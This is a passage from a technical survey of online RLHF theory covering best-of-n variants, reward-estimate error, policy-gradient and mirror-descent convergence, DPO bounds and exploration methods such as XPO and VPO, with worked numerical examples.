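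The theorem applies to one round, and its KL divergence has the arguments in the opposite order from the one in the regret. Expanding the formula for large n and bounded rewards fills this gap:

π_soft(y)/π*(y) ≈ 1 + (1/n)·(1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref) − π*(y)/π_ref(y)).

The relative errors are of order 1/n, so the KL divergence falls like 1/n² in both directions. The loss in value is about β·V/(2n²), where V is the variance of the ratio π*/π_ref under π*. The inequality before the theorem also bounds π*/π_soft by 1 + (C−1)/n, where C is the largest value of π*/π_ref. So when n ≥ C, every response appears in the data at least half as often as it would under exact sampling from π*.

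The next table gives the value lost per round in the three-response example. The rejection sampler is given the highest reward and returns a new draw from the reference policy if it accepts none of its n draws.

| Draws | Best-of-n | Soft best-of-n | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |
| 1,000 | 0.338 | 0.00001 | Practically zero |

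With eight draws, softening does slightly worse than ordinary best-of-8. C appears among eight reference draws only 7.7% of the time, and no selection rule can return it more often than that. This limit alone causes a loss of at least 0.027, so ordinary best-of-8 is close to the best that eight draws allow. With 100 draws, C usually appears, and the learner has to avoid returning it too often.

With many draws, rejection sampling does much better than soft best-of-n because its failure probability falls exponentially in n. The difference matters over a long run because logarithmic regret requires the chi-squared error to fall like 1/t, so soft best-of-n needs a number of draws proportional to √t in round t. In the example, keeping the error at 1/t in round one million takes about 10,600 draws with soft best-of-n and about 180 with rejection sampling. The main advantage of soft best-of-n is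 that the learner doesn't need to know the highest reward or choose a limit on C.

It also never moves too far from the reference policy. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that for every n,

KL(π_soft‖π_ref) ≤ KL(π*‖π_ref),

even if rewards are unbounded. In the example, soft best-of-8 is at 0.25 and the Gibbs policy at 0.92, while ordinary best-of-26 is already at 2.0. They also show how to estimate an upper bound on the left-hand side from the selection probabilities alone: compute log n minus the entropy of these probabilities, and average the result over several sets of draws. This average exceeds the Gibbs policy's divergence by less than log 2. In their tests, 16 sets were enough for a reliable bound. The guarantee is again for one round, and a policy can be close to π_ref without being close to the Gibbs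 policy.

### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, keep the rule of returning the highest-scoring draw but make the number of draws random. Best-of-Poisson takes one draw plus a Poisson-distributed number of further draws with mean μ. For continuous rewards, averaging over this number gives

π_BoP(y) = π_ref(y)·(1 + μF(y))·exp(−μ(1 − F(y))).

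The exponential factor is a tilt by F with KL weight 1/μ, and the other factor, 1 + μF, changes much more slowly. Best-of-Poisson therefore approximates the Gibbs policy for the percentile F, whereas best-of-n is exactly the Gibbs policy for log F.

If rewards under π_ref are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then F equals r and best-of-Poisson approximates the Gibbs policy for r. Khalaf and colleagues report that the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson from π_ref is at most 0.007 higher than that of the Gibbs policy with the same average reward. This difference equals the KL divergence between the two policies, because they have the same average reward and log(π*/π_ref) is linear in the reward. The loss per round is therefore at most 0.007·β.

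The limit of 0.007 comes from evaluating an exact formula numerically, and it appears to be conservative. Evaluating the same formula at several values of μ gives a maximum of about 0.0007, for μ between 3 and 4. With uniform rewards and β = 0.25, best-of-Poisson makes about 3.9 draws on average and loses 0.00016 per round, while ordinary best-of-n loses 0.0068 at its best setting, n = 3. Over a million rounds, regret would be about 160 for best-of-Poisson and 6,800 for best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson's regret still grows linearly, because more draws would only move the policy away from the target.

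Khalaf and colleagues say that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, since one can replace each reward by its percentile. This is reasonable if only the ranking matters, but it changes the objective when regret is measured in r, because the Gibbs policy for the percentile F generally differs from the one for r. In the three-response example, where rewards are far from uniform, best-of-Poisson with μ = 7 loses 0.031, barely less than best-of-8.

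### When the reward estimate is wrong

A learner has only an estimate r̂ of the reward, and picking the highest-scoring of many responses favours those that r̂ overrates. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but has the highest estimated reward. Best-of-100 returns it 1% of the time, and best-of-100,000 returns it nearly always. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.25, the Gibbs policy for r̂ returns it at most 0.55% of the time, however much computation the learner uses.

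Most published guarantees for this situation assume a single prompt and a fixed reward estimate r̂. They concern expected reward without a KL penalty, so they can't be summed over rounds to bound the regret studied here. They do show how much of the loss in reward comes from the selection rule and how much from error in r̂.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* starts with a limit on every method. Let ε² be the mean squared error of r̂ under π_ref, and let C_avg be the average of π/π_ref under the policy π that the learner wants to match. For any method that works from r̂, and any C_avg of at least 16 that π_ref allows, some problem forces a loss of at least

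¼·√(C_avg·ε²).

With C_avg = 100 and a typical error of 0.01, this is 0.025, and drawing more samples does not reduce it. Best-of-n can match the limit up to constants if the learner tunes n and the largest value of π/π_ref is small. If only the average ratio is small, best-of-n can do worse than the limit. Setting n too large worsens performance even when the largest ratio is small.

The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes the chi-squared divergence from π_ref and implements the penalty by rejection sampling. It reaches the limit even when only the average ratio is controlled, and extra draws don't harm it. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose with n and then fell, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism didn't fall.

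Khalaf and colleagues prove that as n or μ increases, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. A developer with some true scores can therefore search for the best setting. In one test, they made the proxy reward misleading for the top 5% of responses. Soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature then improved the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 draws.

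Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the loss of both methods against a policy that always gives the truly best response. For ordinary best-of-n, the bound is

e_max·(√C_r̂ + √C_r) + 2R_max·√(½·log(1 + (C_r̂ − 1)/n)).

Here e_max is the largest error in the estimated reward. C_r̂ is one over the reference probability of the responses that r̂ ranks highest, and C_r is the same quantity for r. The bound does not grow with n, so the loss stays limited if the estimate is accurate on every response.

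An elementary argument gives a stronger result. If best-of-n returns a response with the highest possible estimated reward, the loss is at most 2·e_max. The probability that no such response appears in n draws is (1 − 1/C_r̂)^n, and the loss is then at most R_max. Adding the two gives

2·e_max + R_max·(1 − 1/C_r̂)^n,

which is never larger than the published bound. In the three-response example with an exact reward, the second term is 0.05 after 300 draws, whereas the published bound is still above 0.1 after 19,000.

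The bound of Aminian and colleagues for soft best-of-n has an extra term β·log C_r, which reflects that the softened policy doesn't always choose the best response. In return, it replaces e_max by

√( β·log E_ref[exp((r̂ − r)²/β)] ),

which is small if large errors are rare under π_ref. For the overrated response above, an error of 1 with probability 0.0001 gives 0.037 instead of 1. However, C_r̂ is 10,000 if that response alone has the highest estimated reward, and multiplying by its square root raises the bound to at least 3.7, more than the whole reward range. The theorem is therefore more useful when many responses share the top estimated score.

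The accompanying experiment supports softening more directly. Aminian and colleagues generated responses with a 1-billion-parameter model, selected among them with a strong or a weak reward model, and used a language model to judge true quality. With the weak reward model, results got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline.

How large an n is worthwhile also depends on how much preference data went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses admissible. With M comparisons and a policy at most K units of KL from π_ref, the gain in expected reward is at most

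σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

They also construct a dataset and a policy that attain this bound up to a constant factor, with M replaced by roughly √M inside the logarithm. Since K is about log n for best-of-n, increasing n much beyond pM increases the KL divergence without raising the upper bound on the gain.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons in place of annotators, and they trained smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for tilted policies. All this concerns a single fixed dataset. In an online run, M grows every round, so the useful n would grow too if the objective were reward alone. With a KL penalty at fixed β, more labels don't justify a larger n. In the three-response example, the best n is still 7 even when the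 reward is known exactly.

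## A few gradient steps in place of the exact optimum

Samplers leave the model's weights unchanged and use computing time on every response. Developers more often change the weights by taking a limited number of optimization steps against the current reward estimate. The loss in each round then depends on how close the resulting policy is to the Gibbs policy for that estimate. We can analyze this by holding the reward fixed within a round and calling it r.

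### Mirror descent and the temperature it reaches

Mirror descent replaces the objective by a straight-line approximation at the current policy and charges a KL penalty for moving away from that policy. For one prompt, the slope of J with respect to π(y) is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), up to a constant. A step of size γ from π_k therefore gives

π_{k+1} = argmax over π of Σ_y π(y)·[ r(y) − β log(π_k(y)/π_ref(y)) ] − (1/γ)·KL(π‖π_k).

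This is a KL-regularized problem with π_k as the reference policy and 1/γ as the KL weight, so its solution is again a Gibbs policy:

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y)·exp( γ·[ r(y) − β log(π_k(y)/π_ref(y)) ] ).

Write u_k for log(π_k/π_ref). Taking logarithms and subtracting the target r/β from both sides gives

u_{k+1} − r/β = (1 − γβ)·(u_k − r/β) + a constant for each prompt.

Each step shrinks the remaining gap by the same factor, 1 − γβ. If the learner starts from π_ref, u_0 is zero, and after k steps

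π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp( (1 − (1−γβ)^k)·r(y)/β ).

So a learner that stops early has solved the problem exactly, but for a larger KL weight, β/(1 − (1−γβ)^k). In the three-response example with β = 0.25 and γβ = 0.5, the steps go as follows:

| Steps | Effective KL weight | Probability of C | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.010 | 0.132 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.134 | 0.018 |
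| 3 | 0.29 | 0.189 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.222 | 0.001 |

The loss is quadratic in the gap, so each further step eventually divides it by four. In general, it is at most (1−γβ)^(2k)·R_max²/(8β).

A learner that restarts from π_ref in every round and always takes three steps has linear regret, about 4,800 over a million rounds. It can avoid this with very few extra steps. In round one million, ten steps are enough to bring the loss below 1/t, the rate required for logarithmic regret. Early stopping also does little harm to the data, because the learner still returns C often enough for annotators to correct its estimated reward.

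### What an exact step requires

These numbers count exact mirror-descent steps, so they make the problem look closer to solved than it is. With γβ = 1, a single exact step produces the Gibbs policy, so assuming we can take that step is the same as assuming the policy improvement oracle. Smaller steps tilt the policy less, but they still have to multiply the probability of every response by the right factor.

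A tabular softmax policy stores one number θ(y), called a logit, for each response and sets π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)). A mirror-descent step adds γ·[r(y) − β log(π_k(y)/π_ref(y))] to each logit. The natural policy gradient, which is the ordinary gradient corrected for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, makes the same update. A language model cannot store a table of 10^470 logits, so it has to approximate the step by changing weights that all responses share.

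*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this update for problems with many successive decisions. In the present notation, the update reaches error ε in about (1/(γβ))·log(1/ε) iterations if the learner can evaluate policies exactly. With inexact evaluation, the error falls at the same rate down to a level proportional to the largest evaluation error for any state and action.

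The recursion above explains the floor. If each step adds an error of at most δ to the log-ratios, the accumulated error never exceeds δ/(γβ), because every later step multiplies the earlier errors by 1 − γβ. This shrinkage comes from the KL penalty to a fixed reference. But δ has to bound the error for every response, including those the learner has never sampled.

### Ordinary gradient steps

The ordinary policy gradient changes a logit in proportion to the probability of its response:

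θ_{k+1}(y) = θ_k(y) + γ·π_k(y)·A_k(y),

where A_k(y) is r(y) − β log(π_k(y)/π_ref(y)) minus its average under π_k. The factor π_k(y) is the only difference from the natural gradient, but it matters a great deal. In the example, with the same γ, one ordinary step raises the probability of C from 0.010 to 0.011, whereas a natural step raises it to 0.061. The ordinary gradient first moves probability to B, which is more common. After 20 steps B has a probability of about 0.40, above its final 0.32, and C has only 0.04. Getting the loss down to 0.005 takes roughly 40 steps instead of three.

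Mei and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the regularized gradient nevertheless converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. They used an entropy bonus, which is a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, and adding β log π_ref to the reward turns one problem into the other. For a single decision, their contraction factor is

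1 − γβ·min_y π_k(y).

With three responses, a smallest probability of 0.01, and γβ = 0.5, this value is 0.995. With 10^470 responses, the smallest probability is at most 10^(−470), and the progress the theorem guarantees is too small to observe.

At least without a penalty, the number of steps needed depends on the starting point. Mei and colleagues ran the unregularized gradient on three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy was close to the optimum after 100 iterations. From (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it first moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from that action. For problems with many states, the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that the unregularized softmax gradient can take exponential time or longer, and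 attributes this to the optimal action's small probability during optimization.

Later papers relaxed some of these assumptions. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021) gave the first global convergence result for the entropy-regularized gradient estimated from samples. Cayci, He and Srikant (2021), in *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, replaced the table with linear features and obtained a linear rate up to an approximation error, under conditions on the features and on how well the sampled states and actions cover the relevant ones. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, obtained a linear rate for the ordinary gradient with log-linear policies, where log π(y) is a weighted sum of features of y plus a normalizing constant. They study the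 gradient flow, which is the limit of exact gradient steps as the step size goes to zero, and assume that the features can represent the regularized value function of every policy.

None of these settings is close to online RLHF with a language model, where gradients are sampled, the network is nonlinear, and the reference policy gives most responses a probability near zero. Zhao and colleagues (2024) also object that the fast rates for regularized policy optimization assume exact or unbiased gradients, or value estimates that are accurate everywhere. An online learner often violates these assumptions because it biases its estimates on purpose to explore.

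### What a batch of samples contains

In practice, the learner draws n responses from its current policy and averages their contributions to the gradient. A response with probability p appears in at most a fraction np of batches, and a batch without it carries almost no information about it. The true gradient for that response's logit is p·A, and the standard deviation of the estimate is about √(p/n)·|A|, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about √(np).

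In the three-response example with π_ref and batches of 64, C is missing from 53% of batches and the ratio is 0.8, so the gradient is noisy but usable. For a response with probability one in a million and batches of 1,000, the ratio is 0.03 and only one batch in a thousand contains the response.

The natural gradient doesn't solve this. It divides by p, which makes the average step the right size, but the estimated step is then about zero in 999 of 1,000 batches and 1,000 times too large in the remaining one. Either way, it takes about 1/p draws to sample the response once, and a rejection sampler has the same problem. Shared weights may help or hurt, since learning from common responses can raise or lower the probability of similar rare ones. The convergence theorems for tabular policies don't cover either effect.

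### Slow convergence even with exact gradients

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient ascent can be slow even with exact gradients and a reference policy that often gives good answers. In its single-prompt example, the reference policy gives an optimal response at least one time in six, but ordinary gradient ascent on the logits still needs at least about exp(c/√ε) steps, for some constant c, to come within ε of the highest reward. Best-of-n finds an optimal response to the same prompt in a few draws.

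The average reward rises throughout training, but in the first phase the probability of the optimal response falls until it is exponentially small, and its gradient vanishes with it. This is a severe version of what happens with B and C. A KL penalty doesn't prevent the fall, because getting within ε of the highest reward requires a KL weight β of order ε or less, and a penalty that small doesn't hold the policy back until the probability has already fallen. The theorem is therefore about small β, and it doesn't establish that a learner with β = 0.1 needs exponentially many steps to reach its own Gibbs policy.

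To remedy this, Huang and colleagues periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. Each stage can then use a strong KL penalty and make a small improvement that is easy to optimize. If every stage is optimized exactly with KL weight β, T stages tilt the original reference policy by exp(T·r/β), which moves it far past the Gibbs policy for β. To reach that Gibbs policy, a learner can instead use T stages with KL weight Tβ. These stages pass through the same intermediate temperatures as multi-step rejection sampling, but use optimization instead of sampling.

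Resets make the error in each stage more important. There is no longer a fixed reference pulling old mistakes back, so errors in the log-ratios add up over the stages. Huang and colleagues accordingly require each stage to end within a KL divergence of

1/(64·C_base·T²·log(eT))

of its exact target, where C_base is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the reference policy's probability of giving a best response. With C_base = 100 and ten stages, the tolerance is about 5·10^(−7). If every stage meets it, the final policy's expected reward is within log(2C_base)/T times the stage's KL weight of the maximum.

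For log-linear policies, simplified versions of several popular training methods meet the tolerance using a number of samples and gradient steps polynomial in C_base and 1/ε. Simplified PPO, for instance, takes on the order of C_base/ε³ steps in total. Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps per stage, often with a weak penalty or none. Their guarantees assume that the learner observes rewards directly, and bound the loss in reward rather than in KL-regularized value. The guarantees would need more work before anyone could use them in a regret proof for comparison feedback.

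### Turning the step into a regression

A language model can compute the probability of any response it has drawn, which suggests fitting the mirror-descent step instead of following a gradient. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, do this by drawing pairs of responses y and y′ and choosing new weights that minimize the squared difference between

(1/γ)·[ log(π(y)/π_k(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_k(y′)) ] and r(y) − r(y′).

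Taking differences removes the partition function. If the fit is exact for every pair, the new policy is proportional to π_k·exp(γr), which is an exact mirror-descent step for the reward alone. Applying one iteration of the Gauss–Newton method, a standard algorithm for least squares, to the regression gives the natural policy gradient. Subtracting β log(π_k/π_ref) from the reward before the regression would give the step with the fixed KL penalty analyzed above.

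Gao and colleagues prove that if the learner solves each regression well, its policy performs nearly as well as any policy that the collected responses cover. This replaces the optimization assumption with one about regression, which is much easier to check because the learner can measure the error on fresh pairs. They expect large networks to fit the regressions well. However, they control only the average error over responses that the learner draws, and the contraction argument requires accuracy on every response, so a model with a tiny regression error can still give a rare good response a completely wrong probability.

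*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization* (GGPO), from October 2026, uses a loss with a closer connection to regret. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, start from the adjusted reward

R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

which is the same for all responses exactly when π is the Gibbs policy. Their loss is β·log E[exp(R/β)] − E[R]. When the responses come from π itself, the first expectation equals Z, because π cancels. The loss is then β log Z − J(π), which is precisely the value lost against the Gibbs policy.

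A learner could in principle monitor its optimization error this way, but the first term is as hard to estimate as Z. Training uses small groups of responses to each prompt, and Zhang and Zhang prove that the expected loss of a group never exceeds the true loss. In the three-response example, groups of eight from π_ref give an average loss of 0.074, while the true loss is 0.132. Most groups don't contain C, the response that contributes the most to the true loss.

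Under their theorem, the final policy's expected reward is at least that of a comparison policy, minus ε and a fitting residual. Drawing more prompts and running more rounds reduces ε. The residual combines representation error (the policy class doesn't contain the target), optimization error (training doesn't fully minimize the loss), and an approximation term from the statistical argument. More data doesn't remove the residual, and the bound multiplies it by a factor quadratic in the number of reference resets.

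Regret proofs for online RLHF lack this kind of accounting, but the theorem's conditions are far from practice. Rewards are right-or-wrong scores from an automatic checker, and the condition on β implies that β is more than twice the maximum response length in tokens, while the experiments use β = 0.01. The theorem also applies to whatever accuracy the optimizer reaches, and Zhang and Zhang don't prove that AdamW, the optimizer they use, reaches any particular accuracy.

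The experiments support resetting the reference. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 46.6% with resets every 160 updates and 33.0% with a fixed reference. But if each of the 50 resets had followed an exact optimum, the final KL weight would have been 0.0002, so the better score doesn't mean the model came closer to the Gibbs policy for β = 0.01.

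Representation error can also change what kind of policy the optimizer returns. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that maximizing J over a limited class means finding the member with the smallest KL(π‖π*). In an example with five responses, three of them correct, one candidate policy gives correct answers 93% of the time and otherwise nearly matches the ideal mix. Another gives correct answers 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. For small enough β, the second policy has the higher J. So even an exact optimizer can return a policy whose responses vary little, which makes it poor for collecting informative comparisons.

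### Bounds for reward learning and for DPO

Nika and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give explicit optimization terms for learning from a fixed set of n comparisons. They compare standard RLHF with DPO, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons instead of fitting a reward first. Rewards are linear in d_R features and policies log-linear in d_P features. After t iterations in each phase, and leaving out constants, the loss in KL-regularized value is at most

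- √(d_R/n) + (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β for RLHF,
- d_P/(βn) + (1/β)·(1 − β/n)^t for DPO.

The first term in each bound is statistical and would remain with exact optimization. The other terms are the error from stopping after t iterations. Policy optimization looks very fast here, since with β = 0.1 a dozen iterations bring e^(−t)/β below 0.0001. Fitting is much slower. With 10,000 comparisons, the guaranteed optimization error falls by a factor of e every 10,000 iterations for the reward model and every 100,000 for DPO.

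The fast term depends on an update that can't be computed for language models. The update is a version of the natural gradient that uses an exact gradient and a matrix built from the features of every possible response to every prompt in the data. The theorem also requires that matrix of features to have full column rank. Taken literally, this means at least as many features as prompt–response pairs, so the policy class is effectively tabular. Suitable features can be constructed for a small set of responses but not for text, although Nika and colleagues say the assumption isn't restrictive because one can always construct them.

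The DPO term rests on a more useful fact. For a log-linear policy, the normalizing constant cancels when one compares two responses, and

log(π(y)/π(y′)) = ⟨θ, ψ(y) − ψ(y′)⟩,

where ψ(y) lists the features of y. The DPO loss then becomes logistic regression with a known offset from π_ref. It is convex in θ, so every local minimum is a global one and gradient descent finds it.

With a neural network, the log-ratio is no longer linear in the weights, and the loss is no longer convex. Adding an exploration bonus can make the loss non-convex even for log-linear policies. The statistical guarantee applies only to the global minimum, and gradient descent may stop elsewhere. The bound also measures convergence only in directions that the comparisons cover.

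Log-linear policies make the optimization convex, but they are hard to sample from. A log-linear policy over complete responses generally has no token-by-token form, so sampling from it again involves a sum over all responses. Neural language models are easy to sample from but hard to optimize, so neither kind of policy removes both the exact sampling and exact optimization assumptions.

### Warm starts

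So far the learner has started every round from π_ref. In practice it continues from the previous round's policy, which should be close to the new target if the reward estimate has hardly changed. Suppose that in the example the learner has reached the exact Gibbs policy for an estimate of 0.8 for C, and the estimate then rises to the correct value of 1. One step from this policy with γβ = 0.5 gives the Gibbs policy for an estimate of 0.9, which loses 0.0033, compared with 0.057 for one step from π_ref.

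Whether a constant number of steps per round is enough depends on how fast the estimates move. The following condition comes from the contraction formula and not from a published theorem. Let r̂_t be the function that the learner optimizes in round t, including any bonus. Let D_t be the largest change since the previous round in the estimated reward difference between two responses to the same prompt, and let E_t be the remaining optimization error after round t, measured in the same way as a reward error. With k exact steps per round and q = (1−γβ)^k,

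E_t ≤ q·(E_{t−1} + D_t).

The learner therefore carries over old errors, but they fade geometrically. Since E_t is equivalent to an error in the reward, the earlier argument for KL-UCB with an inexact sampler applies, and the extra regret is at most of order

(1/β)·(q/(1−q))²·Σ_t D_t².

Regret stays logarithmic if the squared changes D_t² sum to order log T, as they do when D_t falls like 1/√t. One new label among t often moves a well-determined estimate by only about 1/t. With D_t = 1/t, β = 0.1 and one gradient step per round at γβ = 0.5, the total extra regret is at most about 16 for any T.

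For linear rewards fitted to scores by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), the fitted part of r̂_t meets the condition up to logarithmic factors, because a standard inequality limits how much new information T observations can contain. The bonus would also have to change slowly. There is no such inequality for a neural reward model, and refitting one can greatly change its estimates for responses far from the data. The condition has to hold for those responses too.

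A √T bound doesn't require a limit on how fast the estimates change. In Lemma 1 of Xiong and colleagues, the planning terms summed over rounds are the regret of an online optimization problem in which the reward function changes every round. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) recalls the classical result that one mirror-descent step per round gives an average regret over K rounds of order √(log|A|/K), where |A| is the number of actions, even if an adversary picks the functions. For 10^470 responses, log|A| is only about 1,080. *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (2026) uses this idea in a full regret proof, with one exact mirror-descent update per round for every context and state. Its algorithm doesn't learn from comparisons, and its KL term limits the size of each update instead of forming part of the objective.

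As of December 2026, nobody seems to have proved the corresponding result for online RLHF with a KL penalty, at either rate. A proof looks feasible for exact steps and linear rewards. For the steps developers take in practice, the obstacle is the contraction factor q. With the ordinary gradient, the guaranteed q for one step is 1 − γβ·min_y π(y). For text, this is indistinguishable from 1, so the factor (q/(1−q))² makes the bound too large to be meaningful.

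A learner can also solve fewer optimization problems and take more gradient steps on each. If it refits the reward only when the number of comparisons has doubled, a million rounds contain about 20 refits, and it can take many thousands of gradient steps for each. This keeps the amount of computation manageable but does not guarantee that the steps end near the Gibbs policy.

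## Optimizing the exploration bonus, or doing without it

In each round, many online RLHF algorithms face other hard problems besides turning a reward estimate into a policy. A learner that collects labels only on responses it already rates highly may never discover that it has underrated another response. Many algorithms therefore solve another optimization problem to choose responses whose labels will be informative, and their theorems assume an exploration oracle that solves it exactly. KL-UCB adds an exploration bonus to the reward of every response. Other algorithms use a separate exploring policy or build the bonus into training. Since 2025, theorists have also proved that a learner with a KL penalty can do without deliberate exploration, though this has a drawback whose size depends on β.

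### A second agent that maximizes uncertainty

In the online algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, the main agent plays the Gibbs policy π for the fitted reward, and the enhancer's policy π̃ supplies the other response. For linear rewards, the uncertainty about how the two policies compare on a batch of prompts x_i is

U(π̃) = b·Σ_i √(z_iᵀ G⁻¹ z_i), where z_i = φ(x_i, π̃) − φ(x_i, π).

Here φ(x, π) is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and b is the width of the confidence bound. The matrix G adds up the feature differences in past comparisons, so U is large when the two policies differ in a direction that few comparisons have covered. The enhancer is the policy that maximizes U(π̃) subject to

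β·Σ_i KL(π̃(·|x_i) ‖ π(·|x_i)) ≤ U(π̃).

This constraint lets the enhancer move away from the main policy only as far as the information justifies. The main policy always satisfies the constraint, so a solution exists.

Finding the π̃ that maximizes U is difficult. U is convex in π̃, so a search for its maximum can get stuck at one of many local maxima. The allowed set isn't convex, because the KL limit grows with U. Evaluating U requires average features, which means summing over all responses or sampling many of them. For a neural reward model, there is no formula for the uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues mention a heuristic that trains five reward models independently and uses the variance of their scores instead.

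The theorem assumes an exact maximizer, but its proof seems to work with an approximate one. The main policy's loss is at most the uncertainty about how it compares with π*. Since π* satisfies the constraint with high probability, this uncertainty is at most the corresponding uncertainty for the enhancer. An enhancer that reached only half the maximum would double the bound on the loss, which the learner could offset with about four times as many comparisons. The exploration step, unlike the Gibbs step, therefore tolerates a constant-factor error. However, no known method guarantees even a constant-factor approximation for a language model.

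Developers use simpler substitutes. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic compared responses from checkpoints at different stages of training, and that Meta also varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2. Another option is to use best-of-n sampling from the main policy as the enhancer, which keeps the KL divergence between the two policies below log n.

None of these methods specifically targets responses with uncertain rewards, and the choice among them can matter a lot. Suppose the learner in the three-response example (β = 0.25) wrongly estimates C's reward as 0. Its Gibbs policy returns C about once in 157 draws. Best-of-8 from this policy returns C only about once in 7,300 draws, because B nearly always appears among the eight and has a higher estimated reward. Sampling at temperature 2, which replaces each probability by its square root and renormalizes, returns C about once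 in 19 draws. But a high temperature makes every rare response more common, including those whose rewards the learner already estimates well, and for long texts most rare responses are nonsense.

### Optimism in the training loss

XPO, the algorithm in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, needs no separate exploring policy. In round i, the current policy gives one response and π_ref gives another, ỹ_i. The annotator's pick makes one of them the winner y_i⁺ and the other the loser y_i⁻. Xie and colleagues then choose the next policy as the minimizer, over a policy class Π, of

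α·Σ_i log π(ỹ_i) − Σ_i log σ( β log(π(y_i⁺)/π_ref(y_i⁺)) − β log(π(y_i⁻)/π_ref(y_i⁻)) ).

The first sum is the exploration term, which lowers the probability of responses from π_ref whether they were preferred or rejected. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the ordinary DPO loss.

To see why this is a form of optimism, recall that a policy π is optimal for the reward r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. Averaging both sides under π_ref and rearranging gives

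β log Z − E_ref[r] = β·KL(π_ref‖π).

The left side is how much the optimal policy would gain over π_ref if r were the true reward. Apart from a constant, the average of log π under π_ref is −KL(π_ref‖π), so minimizing the exploration term favours reward functions for which this gain is large.

In the three-response example, suppose the learner knows the rewards of A and B but has no labels for C, so that rewards of 0 and 1 for C fit the data equally well. The possible gain is 0.069 if C is worth 0 and 0.132 if it is worth 1. Any positive α therefore makes the learner assume that C is worth 1 and return it in 26% of rounds. If C is really worth 0, the labels will correct this assumption only if α is below about 0.12, because with a larger α the exploration term outweighs the evidence.

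The theorem requires Π to contain the optimal policy and |log(π/π_ref)| to be at most V_max/β for every policy in Π. It also uses a coverability constant C_Π. This is the smallest number for which some distribution μ gives every response at least 1/C_Π times the probability that any policy in Π gives it. The learner doesn't need to know μ. After T rounds, the best policy so far loses at most about

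(V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·√(C_Π·log|Π|/T),

up to logarithmic factors. There is no factor of e^(1/β), because μ can be very different from π_ref. With only two possible responses, for instance, C_Π is at most 2 however rarely π_ref gives one of them.

The guarantee assumes that the algorithm finds the exact global minimizer of the loss in every round. The exploration term makes this minimizer hard to find even for log-linear policies, because it adds log π(ỹ), which is concave, to the convex DPO loss, so the sum may not be convex. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as β falls. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes a standard optimistic objective that is computationally intractable in general. The loss becomes convex when β is above roughly R_max, but the optimal policy is then so close to π_ref that there is little need to explore.

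The proof appears to allow some solver error. If training ends at a policy whose total loss over all comparisons exceeds the minimum by Δ, then Δ adds to log|Π| in the bound. For a large network log|Π| is large, so a moderate Δ would weaken the bound only slightly. But when the loss is non-convex, a developer can't tell how far the trained policy is from the minimum. In a preliminary experiment, XPO used considerably less preference data to match versions of DPO that don't explore deliberately. This result supports the exploration term but doesn't show that training found the global minimum.

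A method from the same month, *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO) by Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), applies the idea to reward fitting. It chooses the reward that minimizes

(negative log-likelihood of the comparisons) − α·(value of the Gibbs policy for that reward).

The value is β log Z averaged over prompts, so evaluating the objective requires the partition function. Since log Z is convex in the reward, subtracting it makes this objective non-convex too. Adding a constant to all rewards would raise the value without changing the likelihood, so VPO must also fix the level of the rewards. If it sets the average reward under π_ref to zero, the value equals β·KL(π_ref‖π) by the identity above. The VPO objective, written in terms of the policy, is then the same as XPO's, apart from the scale of α and the use of samples for the average. Xie and colleagues point out that VPO's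 guarantee covers only linear rewards and depends exponentially on the KL weight. Since the two methods share an objective, this weakness must come from how VPO samples responses or from its proof.

### Greedy sampling

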